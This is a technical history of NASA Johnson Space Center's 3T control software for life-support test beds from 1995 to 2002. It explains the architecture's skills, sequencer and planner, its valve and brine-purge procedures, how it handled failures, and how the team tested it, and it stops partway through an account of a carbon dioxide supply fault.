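# Autonomous control of NASA life-support test beds with the 3T architecture

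## The test beds and the control job they posed

3T is a three-tier control program that engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston used between 1995 and 2002 on experimental life-support systems. These systems use machines, crops and microbes to keep air breathable and water drinkable in a sealed habitat. 3T's bottom tier is small pieces of code tied to sensors and valves, its middle tier picks and orders procedures, and its top tier plans hours to weeks ahead. The program came from robotics. A life-support plant has to run for months, but the robots 3T had controlled never ran for more than a few hours at a time, as Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery point out in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*.

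### What the equipment has to recover

The National Academies' *Advanced Technology for Human Support in Space* (1997) lists five functions of life support: controlling temperature and humidity, and managing air, water, waste and food. On a short flight, a crew can live on stored supplies and discard its waste. For long missions far from Earth, Barta, Henninger and colleagues (2006), in *Closure of regenerative life support systems*, favour recycling because it cuts launch mass, reduces resupply and makes the mission more self-sufficient.

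Regenerative life support is the equipment that does this recycling. It removes wastes such as carbon dioxide and dirty water and recovers oxygen and drinking water from them. In a chapter of Lane, Sauer and Feeback's *Isolation*, a book on the Johnson tests, Donald Henninger of NASA adds that a regenerative technology must use few expendable supplies, which usually means using more energy.

Henninger gives figures for two tests with four people. In the 30-day test of 1996, machines removed 112 kg of carbon dioxide from the cabin air and made 86 kg of oxygen by splitting water. That is about 0.93 kg of carbon dioxide breathed out and 0.72 kg of oxygen used per person per day. The water load was far larger. In the 91-day test of 1997, the recovery system treated 110.6 litres a day of water from showers, hand washing, laundry, urine and condensed humidity, or nearly 28 litres per person.

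Plants, microbes and machines can each do part of the job of life support. Wheat takes up carbon dioxide, releases oxygen and yields some food. Microbes break down the organic carbon and ammonia in waste water. Machines scrub gases, split water, and push liquids through membranes and filters. *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* (Edeen and Pickering, 1998) describes how the 1997 test combined all three. Microbial reactors formed the first stage of water recovery, and wheat and machines both treated the air. An incinerator turned the crew's faeces into carbon dioxide for the wheat.

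Living components cause problems, but they can greatly reduce the supplies that have to be shipped. The water system then planned for the International Space Station needed roughly 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg) of filters, membranes and other supplies a year. Bonasso and colleagues cite a projection that the Johnson design, which begins with microbes, would need 250 pounds (113 kg) a year and half as much power.

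None of this equipment can stop for long. One person exhales about half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day. In a cabin of 19.2 cubic metres, the size of the one in the 1995 test, that would raise the concentration by about 0.11 percentage points an hour if nothing removed the gas. Engineers in the 1996 test normally kept the concentration between 0.30 and 0.55 per cent. In the smaller 1995 cabin, it would rise from the bottom of that range to the top in a little over two hours. The microbes in the later water tests could go only five or six hours without fresh feed water.

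### The tests from 1995 to 2002

| Period | Equipment | People inside | Work done by 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | Airlock joined to a wheat chamber | One, for 15 days | Monitoring and warnings only |
| September–December 1997 | Crew chamber, wheat chamber, airlock, incinerator and gas tanks | Four, for 91 days | Moving oxygen and carbon dioxide, from 6 October |
| From summer 1999 | Biological water processor on its own | None | Running the unit around the clock |
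| April 2000–April 2002 | Integrated water recovery system, with two units at first and all four from December 2000 | None | Running the whole plant |

The 1995 test was the simplest. One man lived in the airlock next to a 27-cubic-metre chamber, where wheat grew on 11.2 square metres. Packham's *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* gives the number of plants as 22,000. A ventilation system exchanged air between the two rooms. The man went in on day 17 of the crop's growth and stayed for 15 days, 1 hour and 20 minutes, according to *Control of Air Revitalization Using Plants* (Edeen, Dominick and colleagues, 1996).

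*The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project* (Barta, 2016) describes three ways the life-support engineers tried to balance the gases. For the first six days they gave the wheat full light. The crop took up more carbon dioxide than one man breathes out, so they injected extra gas to hold the concentration steady and removed surplus oxygen with a separate machine. From day 7 to day 12 they adjusted the lamps continuously so that the crop's uptake matched the man's output. For the last three days they fixed the lamps at an intermediate level and let the supply of carbon dioxide limit the crop. 3T had only a small part in this work. It monitored the wheat's climate and nutrient supply and gave warnings.

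Edeen and colleagues concluded that a biological system "can be easily controlled" to deliver a chosen performance. "Easily" is a strong word for a two-week test with one man and one crop, especially since the engineers chose a period in the crop's life when they expected it to exceed his needs.

Two crewed tests followed, one of 30 days and one of 60, with machines doing the recycling and no crop. The 91-day test ran from 19 September to 19 December 1997. Its crew lived in a three-storey vacuum chamber, 6.1 metres across, that dates from 1964, the era of the Gemini and Apollo programmes (Anchondo, Masi and Briggs, 2024, *Creating the Test Environment for Exploration Habitats*). Wheat in the separate chamber recycled the air for about one of the four crew members, and machines recycled it for the others.

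After 1997 the tests focused on water processing, and nobody lived inside the equipment. Volunteers supplied urine and wash water for the integrated plant. The length of the first water test is uncertain. Bonasso and colleagues give 450 days for the single biological water processor, while Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues give twelve months in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*.

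### Two groups at Johnson

The Crew and Thermal Systems Division developed the life-support hardware and ran the tests. The control software came from a team in the Automation, Robotics and Simulation Division. Debra Schreckenghost, Peter Bonasso and David Kortenkamp, who wrote most of the papers on 3T in life support, worked with that team as employees of the contractor Metrica. Their frequent co-author Carroll Thronesbery, a cognitive psychologist by training, worked for another contractor, S&K Technologies.

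The published evidence on how well the software performed comes largely from the people who built it. The life-support engineers wrote mostly about crops, air and water. Henninger's chapter on the four crewed tests has one sentence on the "hierarchical control system" that handled competition for resources in 1997. Edeen, a partial exception, wrote a 1998 paper with Schreckenghost and Bonasso on the gas transfer.

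### Consoles and shifts

Before 3T took over any of the control, test engineers sat at consoles in a control room, watched the data continuously and adjusted control parameters by hand. They used traditional software of a kind that Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*, call "manually intensive". In the earlier tests, Schreckenghost and colleagues report two eight-hour shifts a day and Bonasso and colleagues report three, which makes 112 or 168 hours a week for each console seat. Neither group explains the difference, but the lower figure may cover only the people who operated the control software, and the higher one the people who watched over the whole facility.

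Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted to cut this workload without taking people out of the operation. Engineers would hand over routine monitoring and low-level commands, spend most of their time on other work, and remain on call. Dewberry, in *The Environmental Control and Life Support System Advanced Automation Project*, written at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for the planned space station Freedom, also aimed to reduce the manpower needed in flight and on the ground. Crops are another reason to automate, because tending and processing them by hand burns more calories than they can reasonably yield, according to Lai-Fook and Ambrose (1997) in *Automation of bioregenerative habitats for space environments*.

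Schreckenghost and colleagues acknowledged that someone who seldom touches the controls knows less about the current state of the plant and gets out of practice at handling faults. Packham, who commanded the crew in the 91-day test, gives an example of how being near the equipment helped. The noise in the chamber was so constant that the crew noticed when a pump or motor began to sound wrong, often long before the control systems detected any effect.

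The software team also judged that unattended operation was too large a change for the test engineers to accept at once, so it first set out to show that automation could take over routine work in the control room. It left supervision from the engineers' offices for later.

### The vocabulary of control

In *closed-loop control*, a controller measures the effect of its commands and uses the measurements to choose its next commands. (Life-support engineers also use "closed loop" in a separate sense, for the recycling of materials such as water that the crew drinks, excretes and drinks again.) A *setpoint* is the value the controller tries to hold, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the wheat chamber. An *automatic shutdown* is a programmed response that stops equipment when a reading leaves its safe range. For example, if the pressure rose too high in one of the bacteria-lined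 tubes of the biological water processor, the software stopped the water and air pumps serving that tube and issued a warning.

*Supervisory monitoring* means checking an automatic system from time to time instead of watching it continuously. An *intervention* is any time a person commands the equipment, suspends automatic control or changes how it works. *Adjustable control autonomy* is the ability to reassign control tasks between the software and a person while the software is running. For example, an engineer might suspend one procedure during a repair and leave everything else under software control.

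### Slow, coupled and partly alive

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, describe life support as balancing resources with small margins and minimal buffers. They add that control is complicated by the delayed effects of actions and by changes in the equipment, as filters clog and organisms adapt. They also note that when people are inside, an engineer or a learning program can try new settings only within guaranteed safety margins.

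Dewberry saw slow reactions as an opportunity for automation because they give software more time to work out a strategy or catch a fault. But they also make it hard to know whether a command has worked. Bonasso and colleagues recount a planning meeting in the winter of 1999 at which the team chose cheap pumps that did not report their speed, with a single pressure sensor for eight tubes. The controls engineer warned that it would take three to five minutes to tell whether a pump was responding. Heaters in another unit took five minutes to warm the air and ten or more to cool down. The team often waited days or weeks to find out whether a change to the plant as a whole had helped.

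Coupling means that correcting one part of the system disturbs another. Barta reports that in the 1995 test, the oxygen in the cabin slowly fell while the engineers matched the wheat's uptake of carbon dioxide to the man's output. The man probably used more molecules of oxygen than he exhaled of carbon dioxide. By Henninger's figures for 1996, the machines made about 6 per cent more molecules of oxygen for the crew than they removed of carbon dioxide, while photosynthesis, in its textbook form, produces one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide. Light sets the wheat's uptake of carbon dioxide and its output of oxygen together, so the lamps alone could not hold both gases steady.

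In 1997 the gas exchange also included an incinerator, which burned waste every four days using oxygen from the wheat and returned carbon dioxide to it. The crew drew on the same oxygen, so a controller had to account for both the crew and the incinerator when supplying either one.

Problems affected the living parts of the test beds for longer than they affected valves and pumps. The microbes in the biological water processor took one to two months to form working colonies, so a one-night failure could set a test back by weeks. In 1997, to even out the oxygen supply, the engineers planted and harvested the wheat chamber a quarter at a time, roughly every 20 days. Barta reports that the first crops took up too much potassium and phosphorus, which left later crops short of nutrients, stunted their growth and exposed them to a fungus. The symptoms appeared weeks after the cause. The crop still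 removed the carbon dioxide of 1.1 people on average, according to *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* (1998), so it fell short of predictions but did not endanger the crew.

Kortenkamp and colleagues nonetheless held that existing methods could easily handle routine control of such equipment. In their experience, problems arose when a situation came up that no programmer had foreseen, or when operators wanted behaviour that the code did not contain. Programmers and specialists then had to write the missing knowledge into the software, at considerable expense. For Kortenkamp and colleagues, one of the biggest open research problems was how a crew can safely and effectively interact with an automatic controller on which their lives depend.

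## Dividing control among skills, sequencer and planner

The three tiers of 3T grew out of a dispute among robot builders that *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) traces to the mid-1980s. Most researchers then wrote a robot's control program as a one-way chain. Sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to work out a list of actions, and an execution program carried out the list. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. The execution program also did not check its results, so after one wrong turn the robot carried out the rest of its list in the wrong place.

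Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 used no plans and instead connected sensors to motors through layers of small, simple programs. Subsumption robots were soon moving around obstacles while planning robots were still computing. But there is no record of the most ambitious one, a soda-can collector named Herbert, retrieving a can flawlessly. Large Subsumption programs were also hard to change because the upper layers interfered with the lower ones.

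Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently each kept the fast feedback loops and the slow planner, and put a third program between them to choose which loops should run. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) had already introduced an approach suitable for this middle layer, the reactive action package (RAP), a self-contained procedure that pursues one goal and competes with other RAPs while the robot is running. Gat credits James Firby's 1989 Yale thesis with the earliest description of the three-layer design. Peter Bonasso's group, one of the three, first used a different language for its middle layer and later switched to RAPs, and the resulting system became known as 3T.

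*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes what 3T controlled before life support. A robot at Johnson searched a laboratory for people by the colour of their shirts, for thirty or forty minutes at a time. A robot named Chip at the University of Chicago ran for several hours and, over many trials, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash. Both used only skills and a sequencer. A robot that found its way through an office building to the elevator and a simulated space-station repair robot also used the planner. The team then moved the repair robot's planner and RAPs to an existing test facility with two real arms, which operators had previously driven by remote control. Two people had these arms under the sequencer's control within two weeks, and within a month the arms were swapping parts under the planner's direction. The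 planner and RAPs needed almost no changes, while the skills depended on the hardware. For life support, the team could therefore keep the 3T tools and write new skills for valves and pumps.

Gat explains the number of layers by the kind of memory each program needs. Programs in the bottom layer turn current sensor readings straight into commands and keep almost no record of the past. The middle layer stores what the robot has already done and found. The top layer stores predictions, including plans. Memories go out of date and predictions turn out wrong, so this layout keeps both away from the fast loops that prevent collisions. Gat drew the pattern from robots that worked and does not claim to derive it from theory.

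### Skills

A skill achieves or checks one condition. In the standard form that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues set out, it has a declared list of inputs and outputs and a computation that it repeats while it is active. It also has three short routines, which run when the system starts, when the sequencer enables the skill and when the sequencer disables it. The skill manager passes one skill's outputs to another's inputs and handles all messages between the skills and the sequencer. To grasp a handle, for example, a robot might run one skill that tracks the handle by camera, another that moves the hand towards it and a third that closes the gripper on contact.

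The water plant had one skill manager for each of its four units, and each skill manager ran on its own processor. The specification for the reverse osmosis unit, which forces water through membranes to remove inorganic compounds, has four types of skill:

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Reads all the sensors, shares the values with the other skills, sends commands to pumps and valves, and broadcasts the readings at a set interval | One skill for the whole unit |
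| Query | Returns a value at once | Which position is this valve in? |
| Event | Waits for a condition and then signals the sequencer | This valve has reached the purge position |
| Action (a "block" in the specification) | Changes something | Turn this valve to the purge position |

Having separate action and event skills was useful when a person took over. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues point out in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* that the event skills can keep monitoring while someone else acts.

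The skill manager is a single process that runs one skill at a time. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues warn in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* that if a skill hangs, the others run late or never run at all. This weakness matters more in a plant than in a short robot run. A programmer can ask for a skill to run a certain number of times a second, but 3T cannot guarantee that rate because it cannot interrupt a skill. The water plant used separate processors, so a hung skill in the reverse osmosis unit would not have stopped the skills that fed the microbes.

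### The sequencer and its RAPs

Firby's original RAPs ended in single actions that were supposed to finish by themselves and clearly succeed or fail, but actions on real machines rarely do. In *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control*, Firby (1993) therefore changed the lowest step so that a RAP enabled one or more skills and waited for an event skill to signal that the goal had been reached or that something had gone wrong. Meanwhile, the sequencer could work on other tasks.

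A RAP has a name and a list of arguments, such as which valve to turn and where. It normally also has a success test, a condition that is true when the job is done, and one or more methods for doing the job. Each method has a list of steps and a *context*, the circumstances in which it applies. A timeout sets how long the RAP may take. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues use the example of a robot attaching itself to a spacecraft. One method is to approach and attach with a magnet, which applies if the hull contains iron. The other is to approach and grip, which applies if it doesn't. Both methods end when the robot has docked.

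The sequencer keeps its current tasks on a list called the *agenda*. When it takes up a task, it looks up the matching RAP in a library and checks its success test. If the test is already true, the task is finished. Otherwise the sequencer picks a method whose context fits the current state and adds the method's steps to the agenda as new tasks. Some of these steps are RAPs with steps of their own, so the process continues until it reaches *primitive* RAPs, which enable skills directly.

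For its tests and contexts, the sequencer uses facts stored in its own memory and readings that it requests from the skills. Firby added rules that update this memory when a task starts or ends or when an event arrives, because the meaning of a signal depends on the task. A paper in *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995) gives the example of a robot whose forward sensor detects something close by. The object may be an obstacle to avoid or the ticket counter the robot is looking for.

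When two tasks need the same device at the same time, Firby's design gives it to the task with the higher priority, and the other task fails. If the priorities are equal, the task that started later fails. A programmer can override these rules by naming actions that may run together or that must always give way.

### The planner

The top tier is the Adversarial Planner (AP), a program from MITRE, a research organisation. AP breaks a goal down into smaller goals until it reaches tasks that the sequencer can carry out. It orders tasks only where the order matters. It also tracks clock time, compares results with its predictions as the plan proceeds, and changes the plan when they differ.

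AP builds plans from *operators*. An operator specifies the purpose of a task, who or what can do it, what must be true beforehand, how its parts are timed relative to one another and what will be true afterwards. In one operator for lifting a bulky object, two grippers must take hold at the same time, and each must be able to lift more than a certain share of the weight. A two-armed robot or a pair of one-armed robots could do this, but a single arm could not, however strong it was.

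The name comes from AP's original use, planning against an opponent. AP can look for ways a person or nature might undo a condition that the plan depends on, and add steps to prevent it.

AP's lowest-level operators correspond to the sequencer's highest-level RAPs. To find the right RAP, the planner compares a task's intended result with the success tests in the RAP library. Suppose the task should leave the robot at a particular camera on the station. A RAP for moving to a place has the success test "robot at place X", which matches if X is that camera. The planner then puts the RAP on the sequencer's agenda and waits for the result.

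This arrangement keeps the planner's problem small. The planner does not need separate operators for magnetic and non-magnetic hulls, because the RAP makes that choice when the robot arrives. Gat makes the same point with Alfred, a robot that found its way through a maze in a 1993 contest. Alfred's top layer used exhaustive searches that Gat calls trivial by the standards of artificial intelligence, but they were good enough because the middle layer handled the details.

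### A command's path down and back

Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the flow of control in the life-support tests in five steps:

1. A person sets goals, and the planner turns them into a list of tasks in time order.
2. When a task is due, the planner passes it to the sequencer, where it becomes a top-level task.
3. The sequencer breaks the task down into primitive actions and passes them to the skill manager, which has a skill for each one.
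4. Event skills signal the effects of these actions, and the sequencer records them in its memory.
5. The planner reads the effects of the whole task from the sequencer's memory and updates its own.

In the 1997 test, the planner's tasks included changing the gas setpoints in the airlock when the incinerator was due to burn waste. The order passes down to valves and gas equipment in three steps, and the evidence that it worked returns in two. Each tier has its own feedback loop. A skill works from sensor readings, the sequencer compares events with success tests, and the planner compares results with its predictions.

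Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, divide oxygen management into decisions at different levels. Some are strategic, such as when to plant and harvest to keep the supply steady, and how much oxygen to save for burning waste. Others follow standard procedures, such as keeping the concentration within safe limits and venting a tank before its pressure gets too high. The rest concern individual controllers, which have to start, stop and hold a setpoint. These levels correspond fairly closely to the planner, the sequencer and the skills, although in practice the sequencer also had to handle controllers that failed to start or stop on time.

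On robots, a skill cycled in milliseconds, the sequencer in tenths of a second and the planner in seconds to tens of seconds. The planner could spend several seconds on a new route while the skills kept the robot from hitting a wall. Life support also involved longer timescales. A valve in the water plant took three or four seconds to turn, one reverse osmosis cycle took about four and a half hours, and crop plans covered weeks.

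Life support may not need three tiers. Gat says that "fast" and "slow" only have meaning relative to how quickly the environment changes, and that a planner could sit in the bottom layer if the environment were slow enough. Much of a life-support plant changes slowly by a robot's standards, so speed is a weaker reason for separating the tiers there.

Bonasso, Firby and colleagues give three other reasons for dividing up the work. First, skills can exchange large amounts of data with one another, but only short messages should pass between the skills and the sequencer, so that the two can run on different computers. Second, each tier has ready-made tools for certain jobs, such as choosing among methods in the sequencer, or looking ahead and allocating resources in the planner. Third, programmers normally have to compile skills in advance, but the sequencer and planner interpret their instructions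 as they run, so an engineer can add or replace a RAP without stopping the program. This was probably the most valuable of the three benefits for a test bed whose procedures kept changing.

The sequencer, 3T's middle tier, also translates between plans made of separate, named steps and voltages, pressures and flows that change continuously. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues compare it to a differential, the gear that lets two wheels turn at different speeds. The sequencer turns a goal such as "brine purged" into a series of skills to enable, and turns the resulting readings into facts that a plan can use.

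### Turning a valve and purging the brine

The reverse osmosis unit repeatedly concentrated the water that its membranes rejected, until only brine remained. It then purged the brine to the next unit, which evaporated it to recover more water. Two motorised valves controlled the flow. The *process valve* had positions for the primary, secondary and purge phases, plus off. The *selector valve* could send water to the post-processing unit, a tank or a reject line, and also had an off position.

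Bonasso and colleagues give the primitive RAP that turned either valve. Its arguments are the unit, the valve, the desired position and a time limit. Its success test uses a query skill to get the valve's current position and compares it with the desired one. Its single method enables the skill that turns the valve, waits for the event skill to signal that the valve has reached the desired position, and then disables the turning skill.

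If the valve is already in the right position, the success test is true from the start, so the RAP finishes without sending a command to the motor. The team could also restart the plant from the middle of a procedure, because the sequencer skipped any step whose result was already in place.

If the valve has to move, the turning skill sets one of three output wires high and the other two low, or all three low for the off position. As the valve turns, the event skill monitors a separate set of three input wires. After three or four seconds, the input wires show the desired pattern, and the event skill signals success. The sequencer then disables the turning skill and moves on.

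If the wires do not show that pattern before the time limit, the RAP fails, and the sequencer records a timeout as the cause. Firby calls the timeout the crudest way to make sure that an action always ends in either success or failure. A timeout does not show why the action failed, which could be a burned-out motor, a loose wire or just a slow valve. In the water plant, the slower devices often ran past their limits only because they had aged and needed a few more seconds to start, a problem the team called "activation drift".

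The RAP that purges the brine is one level up. It belongs to a larger RAP that can start any phase of the unit's cycle and has several methods. The printed method applies when the desired phase is the purge and the selector valve currently points to the post-processing unit. It has five steps:

1. Start the main feed pump at its normal speed.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the selector valve to reject, which relieves the pressure downstream.
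4. Turn the process valve to purge.
5. Turn the selector valve to the tank.

The last three steps all call the valve RAP with different arguments. Each takes three or four seconds, so together they take 9 to 12 seconds if nothing goes wrong.

The response to a timeout depends on where it happens. If the selector valve sticks at step 3 and still points to the post-processing unit, the context of the purge method still fits. The sequencer can then try the method again, skipping the two pump steps because their results are already in place. If the process valve sticks at step 4, the selector valve has already moved to reject, so the context no longer fits. To continue the purge, the sequencer needs another method that starts from this half-finished state. If there is none, the purge RAP fails as well, and the problem moves up another level.

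### Cognizant failure

Gat calls this behaviour *cognizant failure*. Gat argues that programmers cannot write a robot procedure that always works, but they can aim for one that always detects when it has failed. Another part of the program can then try something else.

In 3T, a skill signals the sequencer when it loses a condition it is supposed to achieve or maintain. The sequencer retries the step or looks for another method. Firby's version limits how often it may try each method without success. When it reaches the limit, it declares a "futile loop" and the task fails. The planner can then look for a different plan. If the remaining methods fail too, the sequencer puts the equipment into a safe state as a last resort.

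The simulated space-station robot went through all of these stages. When a user disabled an attachment point, the sequencer chose another one from a list. When the new point was also close to the next job, the planner dropped a move the robot no longer needed. When a user disabled one arm, the sequencer switched to the other, and the planner reassigned the later tasks. More serious faults made the planner abandon all the work at a site. If enough things broke, the planner abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

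In the water plant, engineers did most of the planner's job, since the four units mainly reacted to the water they received and needed little joint scheduling. As a last resort, the affected unit shut down automatically. If the shutdown cut off the microbes' feed water, someone had only a few hours to come and deal with the fault, whereas a robot can stay in its dock indefinitely.

### Missing methods and false readings

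All of this depends on what the programmers anticipated. When no method fits the current state, the sequencer correctly detects a failure but has nothing to try. The planner cannot create a new way to turn a valve, because its plans consist of existing RAPs. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues note that someone also has to write a special method for calling in a person.

The number of states to foresee also grows quickly as units are joined. The procedure for one pump in the evaporation unit needed two methods when the unit ran alone. The team rewrote both methods and added five more when it connected the unit to the rest of the water plant.

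A false reading can be worse than a missing method because it may produce no failure signal. In the valve RAP, for example, the query skill that checks the valve before the command and the event skill that checks it afterwards read the same three wires. Exactly one wire should be high, or none if the valve is off. These are four of the eight possible patterns, and the query skill reports the other four as "unknown", so it catches some faults. If the purge wire is stuck high while the valve is in the primary position, for instance, two wires are high and the skill returns "unknown".

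But if the purge wire is stuck high while the valve is off, the pattern is the same as for a valve in the purge position. The RAP's success test is true, so the sequencer sends no command and continues even though the brine has no outlet. The unit might then shut down automatically because of high back-pressure on the membranes, but the shutdown would not identify the bad wire.

The usual defence is to compare independent measurements. Alfred ignored any sonar reading that suddenly put the wall much farther away than before. The post-processing unit in the water plant started up if its own pressure sensor showed no flow but the pumps and valves upstream were set to send it water. A programmer has to think of each comparison separately. Working out which of several parts is at fault is a larger problem. Vanderbilt University and Johnson later worked on it in a project to diagnose failures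 in the water plant.

Firby also pointed out that the sequencer interprets events in light of its current tasks, so it misses any event that affects none of them. In a plant, the remedy is to keep some tasks running all the time, such as the monitors that watched pressures and temperatures in the water units and triggered their automatic shutdowns.

Cognizant failure also depends on the tier above still running. A skill can signal that a pump has stopped, but a crashed sequencer can't respond. During the water test, corrupted data packets stopped the sequencer about once every six weeks, and the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. The team then added a watchdog timer to each skill manager so that the manager could put its own unit in a safe state after five minutes without a message from the sequencer.

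## Building and testing the software before it runs the equipment

The software team began writing procedures for the water plant while the life-support engineers were still designing its hardware. Because 3T keeps the sequencer's RAPs separate from the skills, different people could work on each at the same time. The software had to cover about 200 sensors and actuators in four units.

### From virtual skills to real pumps

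Part of the team started by writing the RAPs for each unit in a Lisp-based language. There were no pumps or valves to command yet, so the RAPs called *virtual skills*, stand-ins written in Lisp that operated a simulation of the expected hardware. Bonasso and colleagues could show the water engineers a simulated unit on a laptop, and the two groups refined the control design over successive versions before the real unit was available.

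The main result of these sessions was a written *skill specification* for each unit, developed from the demonstrations. Each entry gives a skill's name, type, parameters and outputs, and a short description of what it does. A programmer could write the skill from its entry without studying the RAPs, and a hardware engineer could compare the entry with the wiring. Operators could later open the specifications from the plant's display screens to remind themselves how the controls worked.

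As the hardware designs settled, another part of the team wrote the real skills in C and tested them in its own laboratory against rudimentary simulations, also written in C. These tests could expose a badly ordered procedure or a coding mistake. They were much less likely to expose a wrong assumption about the hardware, because the team had built the same assumptions into the simulations.

When a unit was ready, the team installed its skills in the water laboratory and checked the data channels one by one. A circuit board turns the voltage from a sensor into a whole number, or count, and the skill converts the count into a pressure or speed with a linear equation:

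value = *a* × count + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* differ between instruments. A wrong constant or a swapped wire can produce a believable but wrong number, and every procedure that uses it will then act on the error. After the channel checks, the developers used a command screen to switch individual skills on and off. They delivered each unit's low-level control within two weeks of the hardware's installation.

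Next the team installed the RAPs and ran them with the tested skills. If a purge failed at this stage, the RAP was a more likely cause than the wiring. The team repeated the process for each unit and then wrote and tested further procedures to make the units work together.

The initial development took about four and a half months, with roughly a month for each unit and two weeks for integration testing. The team had a head start, because 3T had been running a biological water processor on its own since the summer of 1999. Two weeks was short for integration, which required many new methods, for example in the evaporation unit's pump procedure. The team kept adding and changing RAPs during the long test, and it tried new ones with virtual skills before installing them in the running plant.

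### The pumps without speed feedback

The software team joined the water project early enough to influence the choice of components. It could also build the whole control system itself, starting from the boards that read the sensors. But the software's needs had to be weighed against price and what the available pumps could do.

The nitrifier in the biological water processor needed pumps to push water through its eight tubes. At the planning meeting in the winter of 1999, the engineers considered a pump with eight heads, but it would not work at the required pressure. Pumps with four heads cost too much. The project manager settled on four pumps with two heads each, although these pumps did not send their actual speed to the software.

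The software therefore had to rely on the single pressure sensor to tell whether a pump had responded to a command, with a delay of three to five minutes, as the controls engineer had warned. Before deciding, the manager asked the group whether it could accept the delay. One engineer calculated that, even at 32 millilitres a minute, the pressure would not rise enough in that time to open the relief valve.

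A few minutes without fresh feed water mattered little to the microbes, but the delay complicated the software. Many other devices in the water plant also responded slowly. The team therefore wrote its procedures largely as a mixture of steps that started equipment and monitors that checked it, instead of the usual command followed by a wait.

The shared sensor was probably a greater risk than the delay, because a fault in it could spoil the check on all four pumps. Bonasso and colleagues list pressure sensors among the parts that slowly deteriorated during the later test, but they do not say whether this one did. The arrangement worked at least once when it was needed, in 2000, when the software detected a failed nitrifier pump.

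### Starting with half the plant

If all four units had to start together, the whole plant would wait a month or two for microbial colonies to form, and longer if the first attempt failed. The software team suggested starting the biological water processor and the reverse osmosis unit first.

The engineers could run the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit, with their output going to the drain, while they finished the other two units. This was possible because the biological processor needs nothing from the units downstream, and the reverse osmosis unit takes water from it and supplies the other two. Each unit also had its own skill manager and could run without the missing ones.

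The water team started the first pair of units in April 2000 and added the evaporation and post-processing units in December, in time for the full test to begin in January 2001. During the first stage, a power supply in one of the control racks began to fail, and the team replaced it before the full test. However, the staged start left the engineers only a few weeks to run all four units together before January.

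### Connecting to existing systems in 1997

The team had less freedom with the gas transfer system in 1997 because it had to connect 3T to existing control software and hardware. A diagram in *NASA's Advanced Life Support Program* (Hatfield, 2018) shows the software's data flow, including the crew chamber, wheat chamber, airlock and incinerator, and distinguishes telemetry from control data. According to Kortenkamp and colleagues, traditional life-support software was also poor at handling changes to operations while it ran, so 3T probably had to do most of the adapting.

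Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues (1998), in *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization*, reported that 3T "easily integrated with heterogeneous data systems". The later account by Schreckenghost and colleagues suggests that the connections needed regular attention. Operators shut down the incinerator's control software between burns, so during parts of the test someone had to start it by hand and reconfigure the data links every four days. The control computers also had custom links to the central archive, and someone had to transfer the data logs manually three times a week.

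Some existing controllers continued to operate equipment. In the wheat chamber, for example, 3T could hand control of the carbon dioxide supply to a local controller. Testing 3T alone would not show what happened after such a handover.

### A simulated crew, crop and incinerator

Jane Malin's group, in the same division at Johnson as the 3T team, tested the gas transfer software with a simulation program called CONFIG. *Using Hybrid Modeling for Testing Intelligent Software for Lunar-Mars Closed Life Support* (Malin, 1999) explains how the program works. CONFIG represents each piece of equipment as a device with several modes, such as "open" and "closed" for a valve. Rules determine when the device changes mode, and equations describe what happens within each mode. For a gas tank, CONFIG updates the mass of each gas at regular intervals by adding the net inflow since the last update. When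 a valve opens or closes, CONFIG recalculates the flow paths.

The model covered the crew, the wheat, the incinerator and the machines that removed carbon dioxide and made oxygen. It also included the tanks, pumps and valves that moved the gases, crop schedules, crew activities and some manual procedures. The real sequencer controlled this simulated plant, but Malin's group modelled parts of the planner and the skill layer (Malin, 1999, *Hybrid modeling for testing intelligent software for Lunar-Mars closed life support*). The simulation therefore tested the RAPs and could not uncover coding errors in the other two tiers.

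The 3T developers had already tested the individual pieces of code and their connections to the hardware. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (Malin, Fleming and Hatfield, 1998) describes the CONFIG work as system-level validation of the sequencer. The work used long scenarios that ran at about 20 times real speed. At that rate, the four days between waste burns would pass in under five hours, and the 91-day test would take about four and a half days.

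The scenarios covered normal operation, hardware problems and imbalances in the system, but Malin does not list the individual faults. Malin, Flores and colleagues later wrote in *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems* that CONFIG can represent stuck parts, bursts, short circuits, wear, leaks and drifting instruments, but they were describing the program's abilities, not the faults simulated in the gas transfer tests. Malin planned fuller coverage of abnormal conditions in future programmes, so the first tests must have left some out.

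### The switch that did not happen

The tests uncovered some software problems and some questions about what the software should be required to do. Malin describes one problem in detail. The wheat could receive carbon dioxide from an accumulator, a tank on the crew chamber's side, or from the facility's own supply. When the accumulator ran low, the software was supposed to switch to the facility supply. It usually did, but it failed in the following sequence:

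1. The accumulator fell to its low-pressure alert limit of 83 kilopascals.
2. The carbon dioxide in the wheat chamber was below its alert level of 1,000 parts per million but still above the lower alarm level.
3. 3T stopped the continuous flow of gas and handed control to the local controller without changing the source.
4. The local controller turned on a backup system that injected carbon dioxide in pulses.
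5. The backup system drew from the depleted accumulator, and the concentration in the wheat chamber kept falling.

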